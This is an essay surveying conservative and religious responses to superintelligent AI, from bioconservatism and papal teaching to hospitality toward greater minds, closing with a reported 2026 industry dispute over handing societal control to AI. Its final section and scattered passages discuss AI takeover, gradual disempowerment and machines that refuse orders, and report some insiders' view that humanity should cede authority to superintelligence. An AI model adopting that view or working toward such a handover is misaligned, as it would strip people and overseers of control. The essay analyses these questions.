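Most people who fear a gradual loss of influence to AI want to slow or steer the process. Some conservatives would rather have nothing to do with machines that surpass us, however helpful. They have several reasons, which support different policies. Someone who thinks nobody should redesign human beings may want to ban brain implants but not object to a machine that designs bridges. Someone who fears idolatry would object to a godlike machine even if everyone kept their jobs. Defenders of work and family life worry more about robot workers and artificial girlfriends. People who distrust concentrated power may accept very capable machines if no company or government controls too many of them.

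### Human nature as a gift

Philosophers call people who oppose using technology to alter human nature "bioconservatives". C. S. Lewis, the Oxford scholar and Christian writer, gave them one of their main arguments in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He observed that what we call humanity's power over nature is usually the power of some people over others. A country with aeroplanes can bomb one without them, and people who use contraception decide whether later generations will exist.

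Lewis imagined this process ending with a small group of "Conditioners", who could use eugenics and a perfected psychology to give their descendants whatever character they liked. Traditional morality couldn't guide the Conditioners, because they would be designing morality too, so they would have only their own impulses to follow. Since impulses are part of nature, Lewis concluded that humanity's final victory over nature would actually leave nature in control of humanity.

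The physician and ethicist Leon Kass, who chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics from 2001 to 2005, relied more on feeling. In a 1997 essay against human cloning, he argued that disgust can express wisdom we can't fully put into words. He admitted that people now calmly accept some things that once disgusted them, and his critics often cite interracial marriage. Kass later made a more useful objection to enhancement. A girl who practises the violin for years can see how her effort led to her skill. If a pill gave her the same skill, she wouldn't understand how she had acquired it.

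In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama tried to define what needed protecting. He took human nature to be the behaviour and characteristics typical of our species that come from genes rather than the environment. He based equal dignity on "Factor X", his name for what remains of a person once we ignore accidental features such as looks, wealth and skin colour. He identified it with the way reason, language and feeling combine in a whole human being, not with any one of them alone. He feared that if rich parents could re-engineer that combination for their children, people might stop regarding one another as equals. He wanted regulators to allow treatments for disease and restrict enhancement.

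Fukuyama, Kass and Lewis weren't writing mainly about AI, and some of their arguments apply to it better than others. A superintelligence in a data centre wouldn't change human nature as Fukuyama defines it, because it wouldn't alter anyone's genes. Kass's point about effort applies better, because a machine that wrote a student's essays would also separate achievement from work. But that is a reason to restrict some uses of the machine, not to refuse to build it. Lewis's argument is the most relevant, because his Conditioners work partly through education and so don't need to alter anyone's body. If every child learned from the same superintelligent tutor, whoever chose the tutor's values would have more power over the next generation than any parent or priest has ever had.

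Appeals to nature also face an old objection from John Stuart Mill. If "nature" means everything that happens, nobody can act against it. If it means whatever happens without human interference, then clothes and surgery are unnatural too. Conservatives can answer that by "natural" they mean what suits creatures like us, who do badly as children if nobody loves us and as adults if nobody needs us. This is a sensible reply, but it turns the argument into a claim about what makes human lives go well, which evidence could show to be wrong.

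An essay in the American magazine Compact, whose argument doesn't depend on bodies, calls AI "a moral and cosmological cataclysm" because human beings are no longer the only users of language in the world. Most accounts of human dignity don't require us to be unique, so this doesn't refute them. The essay's stronger argument is that everyday conversation with such machines is the largest social and psychological experiment in our history. An experiment on this scale might seriously harm people, whether or not it changed their place in the cosmos.

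### Pride and false gods

In September 2025, the psychology professor Geoffrey Miller made a religious case against superintelligence at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington, where the audience of about 1,200 included many members of the Trump administration's staff. In the full text of the talk, *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (2025), he called superintelligence "a false god". He said that most American AI developers are atheists who have replaced religion with faith in a machine that will meet all their material and spiritual needs. He reported that they talk of summoning a "sand-god", because silicon chips come from sand. Such a machine, he argued, might seem all-knowing and all-powerful, but it would offer no real love, mercy or salvation.

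Miller offered no evidence about what AI developers believe, and their motives wouldn't show that the machine was bad. His prediction that people will worship the machine is more plausible. The New Atlantis' *Will AI Be Alive?* also expects many people to worship AI if it comes to seem alive, but it recommends stewarding the machines rather than banning them.

The people who build a godlike machine would be guilty of pride even if nobody ever worshipped it, but the people who use it can avoid idolatry. A farmer can ask a machine when to plant his beans without thinking it divine. However, the temptation to idolatry might be much greater than in biblical times. The Psalms mock idols for having mouths that cannot speak, but a superintelligence could answer prayers and might even cure the sick.

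Unbelievers can accept part of this argument, namely that it is reckless to build something nobody understands or can undo, and foolish to treat anything human beings have made as beyond question. But if engineers had excellent evidence that a machine was safe, building it would no longer be reckless, though a believer might still think it presumptuous. A law that rested only on that objection would fail Rawls's test of public reason, since many reasonable citizens couldn't accept its basis.

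### The Pope's encyclical

Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching, to AI. *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), published in May 2026, uses the image of Babel, the city in Genesis whose people start to build a tower that will reach heaven and make them famous. God confuses their language so that they can't understand one another, and they abandon the work. The story warns against pride, but the encyclical also uses an image of rebuilding. Since rebuilding is a form of building, the two images together don't amount to a case against technology.

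The encyclical's demands are also compatible with building AI. According to Associated Press' *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race*, Leo called for robust regulation and asked developers to work for the common good rather than profit. He also wanted AI to serve human dignity, according to Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are ‘tools, not persons’*. In Catholic teaching, every person has that dignity because God made people in his image, so nobody has to earn it by being useful or clever.

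The Pope's views on AI overlap with those of the American right, but he does not belong to it. In August he told Catholic legislators that AI must never erode the family, and encouraged them to support marriage (Vatican, 2026). Most national conservatives would applaud that. But he also wants to ban lethal autonomous weapons and have effective international institutions oversee AI, and many national conservatives distrust such institutions. His tone also differs from Miller's. In September he said that concerns about AI should be taken seriously but that he was not in "panic mode" (CNA, *Pope says concerns about AI 'should be taken seriously'*, 2026).

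One critic, Coffey, argues that the encyclical misses a deeper threat, to experience itself. Regulation and international institutions would probably do little about it. A woman who lets her phone identify every bird and choose every view may keep her job, her vote and her privacy, yet notice less and less of the hill she is walking on. Leo came close to this worry in his August speech, when he spoke of AI "reducing persons and relationships to data and simulations" and of content that distorts young people's desires. But he treats these mainly as dangers to families and the young, and a threat to experience would also affect a contented adult who lived alone.

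### Tools, not persons

On 30 October 2026, Leo spoke at the Vatican to a group of AI experts that included the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*, he said that the future of AI is not predetermined and that the technology must serve the common good. He also said that people must never delegate certain decisions, and that those affecting human life, freedom and the use of force must always remain under informed human oversight. He thought many of the right ethical principles were already known, and that the world now needed institutions able to apply them.

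He also said that "machines are tools, not persons", and warned against giving them rights or legal personhood. His first reason was that AI systems have no body, feel no joy or pain, and don't know from within what love, work or friendship mean. His second was that legal personhood could obscure human responsibility and leave people who suffer harm "to confront a faceless entity".

Unbelievers can accept the second reason. It resembles Chesterman's worry that a manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the driverless car. The reason isn't decisive, because companies are legal persons too, and the law could require a machine to carry insurance or have a human guarantor. Still, a court can summon a company's directors, and it might have nobody to summon in a machine's case.

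The first reason depends on a claim about what machines are like, which may well be true of today's systems but is less certain for later ones. If a machine could suffer, calling it a tool wouldn't make its suffering unimportant. Leo's description also doesn't rule out a machine that reasons about justice and has aims of its own but feels nothing, a possibility Howells-Whitaker and Lazar raise. A Catholic may say that such a machine still lacks a soul, but that would persuade only people who already believe in souls.

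Pope Leo and Miller disagree about what contact with a superhuman machine would be. Leo thinks there is nobody there to meet, and he worries that people will mistake a tool for a companion or use it to avoid responsibility when something goes wrong. Miller describes superintelligences as alien minds, invaders and even demons, which is a reason to keep them out altogether. If Leo is right, much of Miller's language reflects the mistake Leo warns against, because it describes machines as if they were somebody.

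### Work, family and home

Miller argued that superintelligence would ruin five things conservatives care about: survival, education, work, marriage and religion. He puts the chance that it would cause human extinction at well over 50%. But he had found that audiences were oddly unconcerned about extinction, so he spent most of the speech on what would happen if everyone survived.

Miller expected AI companies to offer every child a brilliant private tutor that would teach Silicon Valley's values instead of faith and patriotism. This is a more partisan version of Lewis's worry about the Conditioners. Miller seemed to object mainly that the wrong people would choose the values, while Lewis would presumably have worried just as much about a tutor that reliably turned children into national conservatives.

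Miller thinks machines would take every job, including new ones, because they could learn new work faster than people. AI companies would then earn all the income and pay taxes to support everyone else, at a cost of perhaps $20 trillion a year. He doubts they would keep paying for generations. Even if they did, he thinks husbands would no longer be breadwinners, every child would in effect become a ward of the state, and families would lose the mutual dependence that helps hold them together.

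The doubt about whether the companies would keep paying is reasonable, but the claim about families is weaker. Retired couples who live on state pensions don't usually stop being loyal to each other, and a mother who stays at home with her children doesn't lose her dignity because someone else earns the money. Many families once stayed together because they couldn't afford to separate, but some of those marriages were miserable. Miller's suggestion that people need someone to rely on them is more convincing. A father could still read to his children and look after his own parents, though machines might be available to do that too.

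Miller says an artificial partner might be hard to refuse because it would be endlessly attentive, well informed and charming, and that young people who got used to one might find no human good enough. He does accept some uses of AI in romance. He advises a company whose AI introduces people who want to marry and have children, and he defends it as a narrow tool that isn't meant to become superintelligent. This suggests a more modest policy than the one he recommends, since a government could restrict artificial partners without stopping all work on superintelligence.

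Miller also asks why conservatives who want strong borders would let "alien intelligences" into the country's data centres, where they could multiply much faster than any immigrants. The comparison doesn't work very well. Immigrants are human beings with rights, and many become citizens, so a country may owe the machines something if they are like immigrants. If the machines are only tools, they are more like imported goods, which people usually debate in terms of jobs and prices rather than assimilation.

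The essay in Compact focuses more on the speed of change. A family can renovate its house bit by bit over several decades and still have the same home, but not if the house burns down one night and somebody puts up a different one. The essay argues that AI is changing society too fast for the old to advise the young. Parents no longer know which skills their children will need, and professors have little idea what to tell their students. Edmund Burke feared that the French Revolution would break the link between generations in this way and leave people little better than "the flies of summer".

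This argument doesn't require any belief about God or human nature, and many people who aren't conservatives would agree with it. But it is an argument for going slowly, and gives little reason to oppose a superintelligence that arrived gradually over a century. A benevolent one might even hold back changes that people weren't ready for. The essay goes too far when it claims that free and forced choices are morally the same once people can no longer foresee the future. A student who decides to study law without knowing whether there will be any lawyers in 2040 is taking a gamble, but nobody has forced her to.

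### Who would control the controllers?

Conservatives who distrust concentrated power have reason to fear both the companies that build superintelligence and the governments that might regulate it. Compact argues, much as Kulveit and colleagues do, that citizens whose work and military service nobody needs "will become subjects". It adds that AI could identify anonymous speakers across the internet and suppress unwelcome opinions more effectively than social media companies did.

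Many people respond to such dangers by asking for regulation. The essay argues that conservatives can't consistently ask for this, because they believe regulators are usually biased and ineffective. If they wouldn't trust a government agency to regulate a simpler industry, they have no reason to expect it to control superintelligence after companies have built it. The essay concludes that they should reject the technology now. It calls for ending the pursuit of superintelligence and limiting the spread of AI that imitates human personality and competes with writers and artists.

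The argument against waiting is good, but a ban would also need regulators. They would have to decide whether a cheerful customer-service program imitates human personality, inspect data centres and punish people who broke the rules. A ban might be simpler to enforce than detailed safety standards, as the essay's example of human cloning suggests. But a ban on cloning may be easier to enforce than one on these machines, because few people want to clone themselves and hundreds of millions use chatbots.

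Miller's plan would require even more power. He wants governments to shut down all development of superintelligence worldwide through strict, aggressively enforced regulations and treaties. This is an awkward demand from someone who attacks the AI industry as "aggressively globalist". He answers the objection that China would build the machine anyway by comparing the United States and China to drivers racing towards a cliff. Once both see the cliff, neither gains by going on. That is true if both governments believe that any superintelligence would be a disaster for its makers. If one of them thinks it could build an obedient or kind machine, it will be tempted to cheat on the treaties.

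Miller also wants to use shame, by having people call superintelligence evil and ostracise anyone who tries to build it. In a comment on the published speech, Kaj Sotala objected that this was an odd way to form a coalition, since Miller's targets included the rationalists, a community that has produced many of the people who work on AI safety. Miller replied that treaties wouldn't be enough and that moral stigma was the main form of social power available. For a conservative, stigma has the advantage of not needing a government agency. But it would fall on researchers trying to make AI safe as well as on reckless ones, and the reckless ones might care less.

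Compact complains that conservatives have been "muted" about AI, although it threatens much of what they say they value. This is a fair description of the Trump administration, which has encouraged rapid AI development for most of its term, but it is less fair to the wider movement. At the conference where Miller spoke, Senator Josh Hawley talked about unemployment from AI, and other speakers attacked censorship and transhumanism, the project of using technology to take people beyond their natural limits. Steve Bannon, the populist strategist, has endorsed partial nationalisation of the AI companies, as has the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. Conservatives who agree with Bannon are speaking out about AI, but they have stopped worrying about the power of the state.

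### Would resistance cost lives?

Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year. If a superintelligence could end it ten years sooner than human researchers would, refusing to build one would lead to about six million more deaths, many of them among young children. Nobody knows whether a machine could do this, but anyone who proposes to reject even a benevolent superintelligence has to address the possibility.

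Compact calls it "moral blackmail" to suggest that critics of AI would have to give up modern medicine. It points out that societies already refuse some profitable things, such as child labour, because some goods matter more than production. The examples show that a country may choose to be poorer. They are less helpful when a child would die without the technology, because her parents aren't asking for higher output.

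A better answer is that people could have the cures without the superintelligence. Miller's distinction between narrow and general AI would allow a program that only designed vaccines. The Pope's position allows this too, since he speaks of a responsibility to guide AI, change it and "when necessary, reject its applications". He doesn't condemn AI in medicine, and *Message of the Holy Father Leo XIV* (Leo XIV, 2025) offers good wishes to a congress on the subject.

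It is uncertain how much narrow tools could achieve. In November 2026, Alpöge released a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, as International Business Times reported. The proof came from work with Claude, a general model that also writes emails and plans holidays, which suggests that general ability may help even with specialised work. But Claude isn't a superintelligence, so it may be possible to get many of the benefits while stopping well short of one.

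Miller could also reply that refusal would save lives overall, given how likely he thinks extinction is. If he is right about the odds, that argument is overwhelming. But it doesn't apply to the part of his speech that assumes everyone survives. To defend that part, he would have to say that keeping work, marriage and religion as we know them is worth losing the lives the machine would have saved.

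People already accept some deaths to protect a way of life. Governments allow driving, although road accidents kill more than a million people a year worldwide, because life without cars would be much more restricted. But drivers mostly share both the risk and the convenience. An American who opposed superintelligence to protect his home town's customs would keep those customs, while most of the people who died of malaria in the meantime would be in Africa, and they might have chosen differently.

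## Why do other conservatives welcome such contact, and on what terms?

Someone who believes that human worth comes from God has reason to fear machines that people may worship, but also reason not to mind if machines surpass humans. Several conservative and religious writers emphasize the second reason. They would accept very capable machines calmly, and some gratefully, though nearly all attach conditions.

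### Worth without achievement

The most cheerful argument is in *AI as Liberation*, published in January 2026 by the American religious magazine First Things. *AI as Liberation* draws on Michael Young, the British sociologist who coined the word "meritocracy" in 1958 as a warning. Young thought a society that rewarded only talent would come to treat success as a virtue, and that its winners would be insecure and conformist.

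The author imagines a young doctor who thinks of herself mainly as a graduate of an Ivy League medical school. In the time she takes to put on her white coat, a program reads a scan, compares it with every similar case on record and makes the diagnosis. She will need some other reason to think she matters, and the author expects many people like her to find it in faith. Moshe Koppel, an Israeli computer scientist whom the author quotes, explains why religion might hold up better than a career. Prayer and a Sabbath spent with friends are goods "outside the market by design", and a machine can't keep the Sabbath for someone the way it can write a lawyer's brief.

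This answers the loss of status dignity well, because it offers people a standing that no machine can take from them. The forecast is less certain. Britain closed most of its coal mines and shipyards in the later twentieth century, and church attendance fell sharply over the same decades. The doctor might turn to politics, drink or a chatbot instead. The argument also addresses only people's worth, not who should rule. People who don't measure themselves by their careers may still want to govern themselves. Benedictine monks, for example, have practised this detachment for about 1,500 years and still elect their own abbot.

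### Off the scale

Theopolis Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in the City of God* (2026), by the theologian Jonathan Barlow, begins with two contests. In American folk songs, the railway worker John Henry races a steam drill and wins, but dies from the effort. In May 2026 Aimé Gérard, an intern at the robotics company Figure AI, got blisters sorting 12,924 packages in ten hours, 192 more than a humanoid robot.

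Barlow thinks such contests concede too much, because they treat human dignity as partly a matter of output. Anyone who defends dignity that way has to defend it again whenever the machine improves. He calls the mistake of putting people and machines on one scale "commensurability". He thinks technologists make it when they predict that AI will supersede us, and Christians make it when they struggle to prove that AI doesn't really reason.

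Barlow bases human dignity on the image of God, which he understands partly as the job of ruling and tending the earth, and ultimately on Christ. According to the New Testament's Letter to the Hebrews, Christ came to help the offspring of Abraham and not the angels, although angels can reason and speak. Human dignity therefore wouldn't be threatened by a machine's intelligence either. Christians who accept this can stop competing with AI and treat it as a gift, much as the craftsman Bezalel built God's tabernacle with gold the Israelites had plundered from Egypt. Pope Leo uses Babel as a warning in his encyclical, but Barlow gives the story a friendlier reading. He thinks God objected only to the builders' refusal to spread out over the earth, not to their bricks.

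Brad Littlejohn, who works on technology policy, replied in Theopolis Institute's *Becoming What We Make* that commensurability is "a feature, not a bug" of today's AI. Companies build their systems to imitate people and judge them by how close they come to matching or beating human performance. According to Psalm 115, those who make idols become like them, and Littlejohn sees an example in students who have AI do their schoolwork. He thinks they are accepting a new idea of what people are, in which only output counts. He would still use AI, but he regards it as a test of faith that Christians should face with prayer and one another's help.

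Barlow and Littlejohn could both be right, because Barlow's claim is about what people are worth and Littlejohn's is about what they will come to believe. The number of parcels a worker sorts doesn't measure the worker's dignity, but an employer can use it to set wages, and after a few years the worker may find it hard to remember the difference. Isaac Willour, who represents investors in talks with large companies, worries less. In Theopolis Institute's *Perfect Love Casts Out AI Doomerism*, he recommends AI for studying scripture and for spotting adults who groom children in online games, a job that overwhelms human moderators and harms their mental health. He opposes using it to replace friends or lovers.

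First Things' *The Singularity Has Already Happened* takes a similarly calm view, drawing on the French thinker René Girard. The "singularity" is the supposed moment when machines overtake human intelligence and change escapes control. Girard held that ancient communities kept the peace by blaming a scapegoat for their troubles and killing him. In this account, the crucifixion discredited the habit by showing that the victim was innocent, and so let people look for natural causes instead. The author concludes that the only true singularity was God becoming man, so believers needn't expect either salvation or doom from a computer. A Christian could accept that conclusion without the history, which is doubtful. Europeans were burning witches in large numbers while Kepler and Galileo were at work, and Kepler had to defend his own mother against a charge of witchcraft.

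### Practice with greater minds

Believers have also long thought that humans are not the most intelligent beings. In *An Image of God for an Era of AI*, Moore (2025) objects to Christians who identify God's image with the power to reason, because the Bible never reserves intelligence for humans. The serpent in Eden and the Devil are both cunning.

Public Discourse (2024) published an essay by a philosopher who had taught a class on Thomas Aquinas's *Treatise on the Angels* alongside papers on AI. Aquinas, writing in the thirteenth century, ranked human beings highest among material creatures and lowest among minds. People work things out step by step, whereas an angel grasps the nature of a thing completely and at once. Aquinas held this view without thinking any less of human dignity.

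Kyle Beshears (2026) argues that Christians today are more anxious about non-human intelligence than their medieval predecessors because they profess a belief in angels but don't expect to meet one. He reminds them of Hebrews 13:2, which tells Christians to welcome strangers because some people have "entertained angels unawares". The verse implies that a guest who looks ordinary might have a superior mind. Beshears is writing about non-human intelligence in general, including life on other planets, and not about AI. But he argues that encountering another greater mind would be much less of a shock to people who already believed they shared the world with such minds.

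The verse recalls Genesis 18, where Abraham sees three men near his tent, runs to meet them, has their feet washed and serves them a calf. He turns out to be entertaining God. Later in the chapter, God tells him that Sodom may be destroyed. Abraham asks whether God would spare the city for the sake of fifty good people, then forty-five, and bargains God down to ten. He calls himself dust and ashes and has no doubt that God is greater than he is, but he still argues.

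How far this practice carries over to machines is less clear. Abraham's guest was God, and the angels in the story were God's messengers, whereas a machine would come from a company. No one had to decide whether to create God, either, as Luck's comparison between God and a superintelligence brought out. The tradition also includes fallen angels, who are brilliant and wicked, and Beshears mentions the biblical command to test the spirits. The tradition's most useful lesson here may be that intelligence is separate from goodness, and that the welcome should depend on goodness.

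### Stewardship

Other conservatives both welcome the machines and resist them. *A Conservative Approach to AGI*, published in The American Mind, a magazine of the conservative think tank the Claremont Institute, advises readers to be neither Luddites nor utopians about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that can match people at any task. It predicts that machines will inherit their makers' flaws, which it calls "original sin in silicon", and so will need limits, as governments do.

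The author proposes three principles. States should make their own AI policy where they can, with national and international coordination against dangers to human survival. Americans should build liberty and the consent of the governed into the technology. People alive today should remember Edmund Burke's view that society is a partnership that includes the dead and the unborn, which may mean deciding never to build some capabilities.

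The third principle has the most force because it requires people to refuse something. The second is hard to apply because consent has to come from people, and an engineer can't install it. The argument from original sin would fail if the machine had no such flaw. The author's other reason, that technology should help people use their own judgement, would still hold, because even a perfect machine could fail to do that.

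The New Atlantis' *We Must Steward, Not Subjugate Nor Worship AI* (2025) places stewardship between two vices: worshipping AI, which means submitting to it, and subjugating it, which may harm the people who do so even if the machine feels nothing. Thomas Jefferson, himself a slaveholder, observed that slaveholders' children learned tyranny by watching their parents. The author doesn't equate robots with slaves, but thinks a machine that looks human and obeys every order could corrupt its owner in a similar way.

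The author would therefore refuse lifelike androids and brain implants that join people to machines, but would welcome a robot that does the laundry or a patient electronic tutor. In the author's view, people should want droids like R2-D2 in *Star Wars*, which nobody could mistake for a person. The model is the prehistoric hunter who tamed the wolf, a dangerous animal that became a useful companion. The author admits that a person can befriend a dog but can befriend an AI only by imagining that it returns the feeling. Superintelligence is a bigger problem for the comparison, because humans tamed wolves by being cleverer than they were, and a superintelligence would be cleverer than us.

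### Greeting without merging or obeying

People could talk to a superior machine and learn from it, but keep it out of their bodies and treat what it told them as advice. A small country can receive an empire's ambassador in much the same way without giving up its independence. Its ministers listen to her advice and may learn a great deal, but they don't take her nationality or give her a vote in their cabinet.

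To keep up such contact, people would have to remember what they were talking to. Barlow recommends a daily "discipline of separation", because AI learns from human writing and people easily mistake it for an extension of their own minds. He suggests that people might avoid calling it "he" or "she", or keep it out of some parts of life altogether. Derek Schuurman, a computer science professor, is firmer. In the Theopolis Institute's *AI and the Danger of Ontological Confusion*, he objects to Barlow describing AI as made in the image of man, and prefers to say that it extends a few human abilities, as a telescope extends the eye. He tells his students not to build machines that pretend to be human.

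Refusing an implant is fairly simple because people know whether they have one, but it is harder for them to be sure they aren't obeying. Ministers who accept the ambassador's advice nineteen times out of twenty may still be deciding for themselves if they understand her reasons. If they have stopped asking for reasons, she governs the country, even if everyone follows protocol. Abraham is a useful example because he asked God to justify a decision and proposed a different one.

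### Boundaries and friction

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend or value. Its usual aim can look wrong to a conservative, but few conservatives have been in a position to object. *Making a conservative case for alignment* reports a survey in which more than 98% of the alignment researchers and effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as possible with limited resources) described themselves as something other than conservative.

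Many plans for alignment would have a powerful system work out what people value and then achieve as much of it as possible. A conservative may reply that people live by boundaries at least as much as by goals. A family bans phones at dinner, a village shuts its shops on Sunday, and a college makes its students sit exams. Each of these rules annoys somebody, and a clever system could argue well against any of them. Parents know how such rules weaken. A child who stays up late once can cite it as a precedent, and a parent who refuses a ten-year-old a smartphone looks cruel when most others that age have one.

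A conservative version of alignment would give machines duties and limits instead of something to maximise. The machines would follow local customs and leave people to settle their own quarrels. Conservatives don't object to courts and marriage counsellors, which also settle quarrels, but there the people involved still do much of the work of resolving them. New systems would arrive slowly, with powers that expired and a way to withdraw whatever went wrong.

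*Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* offers support from outside conservatism. It rejects the assumption that people's values would converge if everyone reasoned well enough. Its title comes from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a large quilt. Communities that will never agree can live side by side if they maintain the ties between them.

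Boundaries have also shut people out. Oxford gave no degrees to women until 1920, and those who opposed the change could appeal to tradition. A conservative can say that the university needed to make this decision itself, but a woman who finished her studies there in 1890 had to wait 30 years for it and might have preferred a faster way to change the rule.

Competition is a more serious problem. A town that keeps AI out of its offices may lose business to a town that doesn't, a pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The first town would need protection, and perhaps only a superintelligent machine could provide it. Conservatives would then depend on an all-powerful guardian to preserve their customs, which conflicts with their commitment to limited government.

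### Fellow creatures

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith also thinks that fear is an incomplete response to AI, though he doesn't argue from tradition or scripture. In the first essay of his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, he describes a documentary about Craig Foster, a filmmaker who dived every day in a kelp forest off South Africa until a wary octopus reached out and touched his hand. Carlsmith wants people to approach new minds as gently as Foster did. He accepts that AI may be dangerous, but he thinks the words "tool" and "competitor" don't cover everything it might be, and he suggests adding "fellow creature".

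Carlsmith then turns to Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska and refused to put an electric fence around his camp. In 2003 a bear killed and ate him and his girlfriend. A man who helped clear the site said Treadwell had behaved as if the bears were people in bear costumes. Carlsmith warns that AI systems are instead nonhumans in human costumes, because developers train them to seem human. Still, he thinks Treadwell was right to see the bears as fellow creatures, but wrong to expect them to feel the same about him.

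Schuurman and Carlsmith would both distrust an AI's human manners, Schuurman because he thinks there is only a machine behind them and Carlsmith because he thinks there may be somebody very strange. Dorobantu (2024), a theologian, considers Carlsmith's possibility and argues that even a virtuous AI might have virtues very different from ours, because its body, needs and sense of time would be so different. Courage, for example, might mean little to a being with a backup copy. People could then fail to recognise a good machine, or admire a bad one because it seems human.

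People who can't share a machine's values might still tolerate it, which means leaving it alone although they disapprove of how it lives. The usual reasons for toleration would seem to cover intelligent visitors from another planet, who would presumably also feel pain, want security and gain from peace. Those reasons may apply less easily to artificial persons. A being that never slept, could copy itself and wanted all the electricity in the county might be impossible to live beside, even if neither side was wicked.

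Toleration also depends on the party strong enough to grant it. In 1598 Henry IV of France let his Protestant subjects worship in many places under the Edict of Nantes, and in 1685 his grandson Louis XIV revoked the edict. People would be in the Protestants' position with a superintelligence, which could withdraw any toleration it had granted.

### Is a product a stranger?

The biblical duty is to strangers, who come from elsewhere with purposes of their own. A company designs a chatbot to please, so welcoming one is more like letting in a charming salesman than taking in a traveller. The New Atlantis essay describes Andrea, a fifty-year-old Italian programmer who cooks and goes for walks with an artificial companion called Lily and praises her loyalty. The service costs $15.99 a month for more than two selfies or a hundred messages a day.

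The philosopher in Public Discourse would say that there is nobody to welcome, because today's language models have no purposes of their own and their output only imitates speech, as an echo in a cave does. Like Pope Leo's similar claim, this may not hold for later machines.

Nearly 20 years ago Moore set his theology students an exam question about Aiden, a boy built with cloned body parts and an artificial mind, who asks a pastor how he can be saved. Moore wanted to see how the students reasoned, and his article doesn't give an answer. But being manufactured isn't a good enough reason for the pastor to send Aiden away. Doctors help to make many children in laboratory dishes, and few people think those children are products.

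A sensible test might be who controls the machine. If its maker can change its opinions overnight to sell more subscriptions, people who welcome it are dealing with the maker. If it has aims that its maker didn't choose and can refuse orders, it is more like a stranger and has a stronger claim to hospitality. But it is also more dangerous, which gives people more reason to keep it out.

If a machine really were somebody, hospitality might also be too little. A host may ask a guest to leave, but people who bring a new being into the world owe it more than that, as parents do. One writer in The Anglican, a Canadian church newspaper, thinks the greater danger is that people will come to see themselves as expendable once they have helped build better minds. That is a fair warning to anyone who takes self-effacement too far, but people could undervalue themselves and also fail to give such a machine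 what they owe it.

### Who can close the door?

Christian writers on hospitality acknowledge its risks. Seen & Unseen's *Why we welcome strangers*, which is about refugees, says that welcoming people makes the host vulnerable. The Methodist Church in Singapore describes hospitality as a relationship in which host and guest both give and receive, and which restores dignity to outcasts. Both accounts concern guests in need. A superintelligence might need nothing from us and would be unlikely to be an outcast.

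A host must also be able to refuse a guest. The Third Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to house soldiers in a private home in peacetime without the owner's consent. A soldier who moved in anyway might be polite and helpful, but the family wouldn't be offering him hospitality. Similarly, people can welcome a machine they can send away. Once they can't send it away, they may still be courteous to it, but they no longer control their own home.

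Genesis 19 has a story about this too. Lot takes two angels into his house in Sodom, and a mob surrounds it. He goes out to reason with the mob and shuts the door behind him. When the mob threatens to break it down, the angels pull Lot back inside and shut the door themselves. In the morning they tell him to flee, and when he hesitates they lead him out of the city by the hand. The angels save his life, but by then they are making the decisions. Lot is lucky that they mean him well, because he has no way of checking their intentions.

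## Should people ever hand power to superintelligent AI by choice?

A country might knowingly vote to transfer its governing decisions to a superintelligence, unlike Lot, who never agreed to put the angels in charge. People in the AI industry call this a handover, and in November 2026 some of the industry's leaders argued publicly about whether any of them wanted one.

### The dispute of November 2026

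The argument had been building since 22 October, when Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave a lecture at Harvard on the "silent consensus", his term for a widespread belief in the industry that machines will replace people as the driving force of society. He said people hold this belief because they think the change is inevitable, not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay based on the lecture that gives only his own views, Ball imagines a company whose AI systems work better without human help, so competition pushes the owners to stop directing it. That is closer to gradual disempowerment than to a handover, because nobody decides that machines should govern.

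In early November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that people should not cede control of the future to superintelligence, and that this requirement should limit progress in AI. He also opposed a future in which people perform whatever tasks AI systems judge worth rewarding, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. This sounds like a reference to *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that AI systems might one day distribute resources according to what they judged worth rewarding in humans. On 18 November Altman called handing control to AI a "terrible idea" and said it could happen by accident or by design, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026).

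On 22 November, after an Anthropic mathematician had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI" (Common Dreams, *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*). He warned that people might lose control of a machine a thousand times more capable than they are, and asked the industry to stop assuming that superintelligence is inevitable. *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he also expected such a machine to do research too fast for people to understand or monitor.

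Altman and Wang had not named Anthropic, but the news site Axios did on 25 November. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that rival executives were objecting to a view common inside the company. Unnamed sources said that some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also cited an old company slide, made public in a lawsuit, that described Anthropic's vision for a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a ...". Ball told Axios that the view was "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles and that some people there thought it good. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

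Amodei's own public statements had been more limited. In February he told The New York Times that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". The same month he told CBS that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons to defend themselves. In 2024 he had predicted that AI systems would lead research projects and give orders to human scientists. These remarks are mostly about jobs machines might do. The passage about distributing resources comes closer to government, since much of politics is about who gets what. But Amodei presented it as one possibility among others and said the machines' judgements could derive from human values.

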